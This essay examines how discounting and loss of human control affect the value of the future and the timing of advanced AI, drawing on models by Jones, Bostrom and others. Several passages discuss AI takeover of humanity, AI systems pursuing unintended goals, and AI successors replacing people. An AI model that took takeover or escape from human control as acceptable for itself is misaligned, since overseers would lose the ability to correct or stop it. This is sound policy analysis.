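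MacAskill tentatively gives bad things 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones. If each unit of resources could produce equally intense happiness or suffering, using 9% to 20% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel out the good done with the rest. The share would be far smaller on a bounded view that counts good and bad separately.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if people could prevent such threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly great future on every kind of view they consider except linear ones. They haven't studied threats in depth, and few people publish on them, partly for fear of giving others ideas. The size of this danger is therefore very uncertain.

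### Control by everyone or by a few

Trade can recover value only if someone with power wants the right things. Suppose one person in 10,000 does. A group of ten rulers chosen at random would have a 0.1% chance of including such a person, a group of 10,000 would have a 63% chance, and a group of 100,000 would almost certainly include one.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. Larger groups find it harder to coordinate and are more prone to conflict. The estimate covers only the chance of a near-best future and leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power. Someone who values self-government in itself would want everyone to have a say, even if a million people could run the galaxy just as well.

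However, Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on human takeover mentioned earlier, thinks a human takeover may be worse than an AI one. A person who takes over the world is more likely than most to be narcissistic or sadistic, and may want revenge. An AI takeover would mean that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good values. Davidson also expects such a system to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although the ruler could avoid many of them by taking AI advice.

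Davidson only leans towards this conclusion and gives reasons to doubt it. AI values could vary more widely than human ones, so the systems that seized power might be unusually bad. Developers may also come to train AI mostly on automated tasks. A system trained that way might care about finishing projects on time and writing tidy code, and fill the universe with things of little value to anyone.

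Readers of the essay raise two further objections. One is that AI systems often learn goals their developers didn't intend, such as looking for rulers in medical images instead of tumours. The other is that an AI takeover seems much more likely than a human takeover to cause extinction, since almost no competent human wants that, and humanity could one day recover from even a terrible dictator. Another reader answers that no human has ever had absolute power, and that a dictator with AI companions might not need other people at all.

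The chance of recovery is the best reason to think a human takeover would be less bad, but recovery depends on the dictator eventually dying or losing power. Either takeover would end self-government for almost everyone. Human control includes dictatorship, so it is a poor guide to how good the future will be.

### Losing control without a takeover

Humans could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces human labour and thought. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated and content, and workers nobody needs can't gain much by striking.

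David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if every AI system faithfully served its owner. Civilisation could still drift towards outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake. He compared humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

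*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers such scenarios about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, partly because people could deal with the problems as they appeared. That reasoning holds as long as voters and owners still have real power. But if each step takes away some of that power, people who wait for clear evidence will be less able to act on it.

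Two other critiques question the argument's assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. An early enough public backlash could interrupt that progress. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* expresses doubt that present institutions serve people as well as the argument requires, and if they don't, humans have less control to lose.

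### Can early decisions last?

Less of the far future would be at stake if humans could later regain control, or if the effects of present choices faded. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that the effects of some choices made this century could last as long as civilisation does.

A dominant government could, for example, build an AI system whose only goal was to enforce a particular constitution, and put it in charge of the police and army. The government could store copies of the system in many places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still interpreted the constitution the same way. Rulers could also live indefinitely, or design the next generation to agree with them. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first could keep them.

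A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. It could use 10 years in power to secure the next 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime had a 90% chance of surviving each of these periods, it would have about a 17% chance of surviving the first 17, which total over a million years. If it instead had a 90% chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting a million years would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁶.

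No regime in history has come close to lasting that long. MacAskill responds that past rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and faced rivals and new inventions, and that technology could remove all of these obstacles. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Lasting lock-in is therefore possible, but nobody has tested whether an AI system could preserve a constitution for even a century. MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

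Lasting lock-in could also end human control, even if humans chose it freely. A generation that fixed the laws forever would have enormous control over the future and leave its descendants almost none. If its choice was good, the resources might still be used well, but later people could neither correct its mistakes nor govern themselves.

### What is the aim of human control worth?

The UK government says it wants to keep humans in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it plans to use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The first of its four proposed guardrails is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future. These proposals mainly protect self-government and the ability to correct mistakes. They don't specify what people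 should want from AI, which has the largest effect on *F*.

The value of the aim depends on the discount rate and on the reason for wanting control. Suppose humans lose control peacefully and everyone on Earth stays alive. The table compares three things they could have gained by keeping it:

- **Better use of resources.** The solar future, starting in year 1,000, is worth its full value instead of a fifth of it.
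- **Correction.** In year 100, people fix a mistake that would otherwise cost everyone on Earth a tenth of their welfare from then on.
- **Self-government.** Having a say in their own future is worth 5% of welfare to everyone on Earth, starting now.

The figures are in person-years, weighted by date:

| Gain from control | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5% | δ = 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of resources | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 5.5 million |
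| Correction | 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 860 million |
| Self-government | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹¹ | 14 billion |

With no discounting, almost all the value of control comes from how people would use the Sun's energy a thousand years from now. That is still true at a discount rate of 0.5%, the UK's figure for pure time preference. At 3.5%, self-government on Earth is worth about 2,600 times as much as better use of that energy.

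The 5% and the tenth are guesses, but changing either even a hundredfold wouldn't affect which gain is largest at a discount rate of 0 or 0.5%. At 3.5%, the gain from self-government would be smaller than the gain from correction if self-government were worth less than about 0.3% of welfare.

Human control therefore still has value under high discounting, but its purpose changes. At 3.5%, half the value of a steady future on Earth comes in the next 20 years, so flourishing mostly means how well people live over the next few decades. The ability to correct mistakes is then valuable mainly if people use it soon. At that rate, fixing a mistake in year 10 would be worth about 23 times as much as fixing it in year 100, while without discounting the two would be worth almost exactly the same.

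## How do discounting and loss of control change when to build advanced AI?

Advanced AI could make people much richer and help them live far longer, but it could also kill everyone. Waiting may make it safer, though many people who would have benefited will die in the meantime. Two formal models compare these gains with the risk, one for society as a whole and one only for people alive today.

### Growth against extinction

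Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that a society can run a powerful AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and humanity faces a yearly extinction hazard *h*. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and any survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. With *N* people and a discount rate of δ, expected welfare is:

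$$e^{-hT} \times \frac{N}{\delta} \times u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

Here $c_0$ is consumption today, *u* is the yearly welfare it gives, and being dead counts as zero welfare. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. By running the AI for another year, society loses *h* × *v* and gains *g*, so it should stop when *v* = *g*/*h*.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. *v* rises as people get richer, because their lives are better and extra money is less useful to them.

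Suppose the AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society should run it until *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on μ, the Ramsey rule's measure of how fast extra money loses value (also called risk aversion). If μ is 1 (log utility), *v* rises by 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold. It reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times today's level. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

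If μ is 2, yearly welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7. *v* is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, so society should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If μ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance.

At a hazard of 2%, *g*/*h* is 5, below today's *v*, so society shouldn't start the AI at all for each of these values of μ. Jones made up both hazards for illustration, so the model is more useful for showing how sensitive the answer is than for choosing a number of years.

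The discount rate δ doesn't affect when to stop. A lower δ raises the value of the future that extinction would destroy, but it raises the value of the extra consumption in the same proportion, so N/δ cancels out. Because the population N cancels too, the answer is the same for ten billion people as for the 3.8 × 10²⁰ people of the solar future.

The risk worth accepting depends on a person's income. With a μ of 2, someone living on half the average US consumption has a *v* of only 2.5 and would accept the 2% hazard that the average American should refuse.

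### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second version, the extinction risk comes once, when society adopts the AI, and growth then rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| μ | Faster growth | Infinite consumption at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

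With a μ of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because welfare has a ceiling and rich societies are already near it. Extra years of life aren't limited by that ceiling, so halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, justifies much more risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly cautious result about growth. The planner in their model would pay a lot to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up the technology if some risk remained. This result changes only if welfare from consumption is unbounded, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

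Discounting matters in this version because the benefits arrive over time, but it can raise or lower the risk worth taking. Let *d* be the discount rate minus the birth rate, and *m* the death rate. When welfare is near its ceiling, the total value of the future is roughly proportional to 1/(*d* + *m*). Jones starts with *d* and *m* both at 1%. Halving the death rate then lowers *d* + *m* from 2% to 1.5%, which would justify a 25% risk even without any extra consumption. If *d* is instead −0.45%, because the birth rate exceeds the discount rate, halving the death rate lowers *d* + *m* from 0.55% to 0.05%. That makes the future 11 times as valuable, which would justify a 91% risk.

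If the death rate stays the same, lower discounting favours caution instead, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With infinite consumption and a μ of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%.

The 91% figure relies on population growth, since fewer deaths with the same birth rate mean ever more people. Jones replies with a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, so a risk of up to 50% would still be acceptable on the total view. But if energy or space limits how many people can live at once, longer lives leave room for fewer births. On the total view, longer lives would then be no gain in themselves, and the acceptable risk would fall back towards the figures for economic growth alone.

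### How long should people alive today wait?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything) went well, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when:

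$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 97\%$$

Bostrom compares building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The highest risk worth accepting depends heavily on how much life the surgery adds. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, that risk would be 33%. If people discounted their later years at 3%, it would be 44% even with the full 1,400, since most of those years are very far away.

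The threshold also compares launching now only with never launching. A 90% risk would pass the test, but launching would still be a mistake if a few years of safety work could cut the risk to 10%.

Bostrom therefore adds safety progress. Let $m_0$ be the yearly chance of death before launch (1 in 40, or 2.5%), $m_1$ the chance after a successful launch (0.07%), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People should wait until the risk has fallen to:

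$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

At that point, the safety gained from waiting a little longer balances the deaths that would occur during the wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. People should launch after 9.4 years, when the risk reaches 19%. If it halved every year, they should launch after 3.9 years, when it reaches 3%. If it fell by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk too little.

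The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but Bostrom also gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the wait in the first example would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. The best answer is between the two, because people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age.

### Why discounting can favour waiting or haste

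Discounting at 3% lengthens the wait if life after a successful launch is only longer, but shortens it if life is also much better. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year:

| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
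| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

The risk at which people should launch is now the product of two factors:

$$p^* = \left(1 - \frac{A}{C}\right) \times \frac{m_0+\delta}{m_0+\delta+r}$$

*A* is the discounted value of life if nobody ever launches, and *C* is the discounted value of life after a safe launch today. The first factor measures how much people stand to gain. Discounting lowers it because most of the extra years come late, while a failed launch would take away years that come soon. Discounting raises the second factor, which compares impatience with the speed of safety work.

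If advanced AI only makes life longer, a 3% discount rate cuts the first factor from 0.97 to 0.44. This outweighs the second factor's rise from 0.19 to 0.34, so people should wait for a lower risk. If AI also makes life twice as good, the first factor falls only to 0.72. Each year of waiting then means living an ordinary year instead of a good one, which an impatient person minds more.

People may also value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. Bostrom models this with a curve fitted to surveys about length of life, and the threshold without discounting falls from 97% to about 93%. The effect is small because the curve is much gentler than the ones Jones uses for consumption. The threshold could fall much further if the value of a long life had a ceiling.

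Safety work may also speed up once researchers can study the finished system instead of guessing how it will behave. Bostrom expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then slower progress as the easier problems run out. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would justify a longer pause, because fewer people would die during it.

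### Who bears the risk, and who decides?

A single launch date exposes everyone to the same risk, but people have different amounts to lose. In the example without discounting, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would make the best launch date earlier.

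The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery analogy is weak here because patients choose surgery for themselves, whereas launching superintelligence would also endanger everyone who had refused.

The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Readers who discussed the paper online pointed out the strange implication that killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would pass the model's test, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own model and says that treating extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths could lead to more cautious answers.

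Häggström mainly objects that the paper leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that they matter. Häggström also says that living people care about more than their own wellbeing, and doubts that most would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom argues that concern for others roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers. This argument covers only people who are already alive, so it doesn't address the concerns of someone who wants humanity to continue after them.

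In the online discussion, Bostrom replied that the paper works out one moral view, which could be part of a more plausible overall view. He said the earlier papers did the same for the opposite view. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. Critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

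Even a modest concern for future generations greatly changes how long to wait. One reader suggested testing this by supposing that people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example above, that would extend the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cut the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to 6%.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a case for speed that he can then disown as a mere calculation. Bostrom does state in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development into secret military projects or turning into a permanent ban. But the paper ends with a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that readers could easily take as advice. The 97% figure leaves out both future people and the option of waiting, so it is not a recommendation.

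### What if people survive without control?

Both models treat the bad outcome as death, but people could survive an AI takeover. Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could therefore be higher than 97%, perhaps even 100%.

It would be 100% if life after a takeover were at least as good as the 40 years people could otherwise expect. But the same medicine could also prolong a terrible life. If a takeover meant 1,400 years that were as bad as the successful future is good, launching would be worthwhile only when:

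$$(1-x) \times 1400 - x \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 49\%$$

In the simple version of Jones's model, survival makes running the AI more attractive. Suppose a takeover leaves everyone with half their present welfare, or kills half of them and leaves the rest as well off as before. With 10% growth, the best running times and the total risks they involve become:

| Yearly hazard | μ | If the bad outcome is extinction | If half of present welfare remains |
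|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 years, 33% risk | 70 years, 50% risk |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 years, 4% risk | 10 years, 10% risk |
| 2% | 1 | Never start | 20 years, 33% risk |
| 2% | 2 | Never start | 4 years, 8% risk |

The discount rate still cancels out, because the survivors' welfare also continues for ever at a steady level.

Humans could also lose control even if everything else goes well. In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, an AI has taken over the main decisions and uses its power to make people's lives as good as possible. If self-government is worth 5% of welfare, as in the earlier comparison, losing it would outweigh the entire gain from faster growth in Jones's second version with a μ of 2, so society should refuse the AI even if it carried no risk of extinction. In Bostrom's model, the same loss would leave the threshold at about 97%, because 95% of 1,400 good years is still far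 more than 40.

### What if valuable successors remain?

AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation worth *f* times as much as the human-run one. This possibility doesn't affect Bostrom's model, which counts only existing people. For a planner who counts the AI successors, each limit on acceptable risk in Jones's second version rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). With faster growth and a μ of 2, the limit rises from 4.9% to 6.1% if *f* is 0.2, and to 49% if *f* is 0.9.

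Bostrom's timing formula can also be adapted to the total view. If nearly all the value comes after launch, individual deaths hardly affect the best date, because new people replace those who die. Delay is costly only because humanity might go extinct from some other cause while it waits, at a yearly hazard *h*, and because of any pure time preference. Society should launch when the risk of takeover, *p*, has fallen far enough that:

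$$p \times (1-f) = \frac{h+\delta}{h+\delta+r}$$

Suppose *h* is 0.1% a year, and the risk of takeover again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The best waits are:

| *f* | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 44 years | 28 years | 22 years |
| 0 | 38 years | 21 years | 16 years |
| 0.2 | 36 years | 19 years | 14 years |
| 0.9 | 16 years | No wait | No wait |

With no discounting and an *f* of 0, society should wait four times as long as people who care only about themselves. This fits Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that safety matters far more than speed. Discounting always shortens the wait here, unlike in the model for existing people, because a delay postpones nearly everything of value. (At much higher rates the distant future no longer dominates, and the formula stops being a good guide.)

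A rough guess of *f* is good enough if the AI-run future would be worth much less than the human-run one, because an *f* of 0.2 shortens the wait by only two years. The accuracy of the guess matters far more when *f* is close to 1.

### What if the technology arrives in 2027?

If superintelligence were decades away, most of this waiting could happen before anyone was able to build it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect it much sooner. They think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

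The group's main evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. This is therefore a good reason to take short timelines seriously, but the forecasts could change just as quickly again.

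If the forecast is right, there is little time for safety work before the capability exists. If that work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, one year would lower a 50% risk only to 45%. People who cared only about themselves should then pause for about eight more years, and society should pause for about 20 on the total view, with a δ of 0.5% and an *f* of 0.

A single company could hardly pause for that long. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such a system. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly because they believe companies are not on track to make these systems safe.

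If researchers could instead halve the risk every year once they had the real system to study, the pause for existing people would shrink from eight years to less than four. Nobody knows how fast that work would go, and it can't be inferred from a forecast of when the technology will arrive.
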